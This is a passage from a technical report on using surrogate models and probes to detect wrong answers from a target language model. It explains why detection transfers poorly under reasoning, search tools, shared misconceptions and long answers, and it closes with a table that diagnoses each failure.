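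On competition mathematics, reasoning could improve both the accuracy of the answers and the AUROC of the probe, especially for Gemma. Srey and colleagues suspected that averaging over a long text dilutes the useful part, so they tried averaging only over the tokens of the final answer. This helped some hidden-state probes but severely hurt several probability-based ones. A user whose target model reasons at length should therefore train and test any detector on answers in that format, and give the surrogate as much of the reasoning as the API returns.

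Transfer can also fail when the target uses search or other tools, because it may have information that the surrogate could not have learned. If a regulator published a warning about two medications last month, a target with web search can report it correctly, but a surrogate trained a year earlier gives that answer a low probability. The surrogate may even give a higher probability to an outdated answer that the target produces when its search fails.

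The closest evidence is the near-chance transfer to and from Natural Questions, where the researchers put a passage in the prompt instead of letting the model search. The detectors may have failed because a model given a passage can misread it, whereas a model working from memory fails to recall a fact. But the dataset changed along with the passage, and Goldshtein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The obvious remedy is to give the surrogate the same sources the target used, as *Grounding Probes* does with retrieved passages.

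Surrogates can also share the target's misconceptions. Suppose the surrogate gives a share *m* of the target's wrong answers the same high score as its right answers and detects all the other errors. Then:

AUROC = 1 − *m*/2

If *m* is one half, the AUROC is at most 0.75. Selective prediction suffers more, because no threshold can separate the shared errors from the right answers. If the target is right 90% of the time, accepting only the high-scoring answers still leaves an error rate of 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% limit in the hospital example.

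Such overlap is common, according to Kim and colleagues and the test on Colombian law. In a field where most models make the same mistake, even a surrogate from another developer may not help, and the user needs another source, such as a database or an expert.

Finally, a long answer can be mostly right but still contain errors. In the test with short texts, Qwen3-8B's 50 texts about artworks contained 603 claims, or about 12 each, and 85.6% of the claims were correct. If errors fell at random, about 85% of such texts would contain at least one, so labeling whole texts as right or wrong would mark most of them wrong. An average over all tokens would also hide a single wrong date, as it does with perplexity.

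Scoring each claim separately is better but difficult. Benchmark-trained probes stayed useful on average in this test but came close to chance on some topics. Srey and colleagues also ran the claims through a surrogate model. Probes on the surrogate's internal signals could match probes on those of the model that wrote the claims, depending on the surrogate and the type of signal. Grading the claims is also difficult. In a check against human labels, one automatic grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked all 104 claims about books as true, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 mini instead.

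### Diagnosing a failed transfer

A single AUROC over the whole test set doesn't show why transfer fails. To look for the cause, the user can break the test answers down by subject, length, use of search and agreement with the surrogate, and read the wrong answers with the highest scores and the right answers with the lowest.

Breakdowns by group are imprecise when the test set is small. If 200 test answers include 60 wrong ones spread evenly across four subjects, each subject has only 15 wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.70 in one subject has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.85. Only large differences between groups are worth acting on, and the user should confirm any remedy on newly labeled answers.

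| Symptom in the test data | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AUROC is as expected, but scores are too high or too low | The target's accuracy differs from that of the surrogate or the training models | Refit the calibration curve on about 100 labels |
| The AUROC is good overall but near 0.5 among different answers to the same question | The score measures only the difficulty of the question | Use a score that reads the answer |
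| Many right answers to hard questions score low | The target is much stronger than the surrogate | Use a stronger surrogate or a judge trained on labeled answers |
| The score works on factual questions but not on multi-step problems | The surrogate can't follow the reasoning or doesn't receive it | Give the surrogate the worked solution, or sample the target |
| Right answers about recent events or retrieved documents score low | The target used search or tools | Give the surrogate the same sources |
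| Wrong answers score high, and both models agree on them | The models share a misconception | Check against an outside source, or try a surrogate from another developer |
| Long answers with and without errors get similar scores | One error has little effect on an average over the text | Split the answer into claims and score each one |
| A trained detector does no better than answer length or entropy | The questions differ from its training data | Retrain it on labels from the new task |
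| The AUROC is clearly below 0.5 | The detector learned the opposite direction on its training data | Refit it on labels from the target instead of just reversing the score |
| The method that won on open models loses to a simple baseline | The ranking of methods did not transfer | Compare the methods again on the target's answers |
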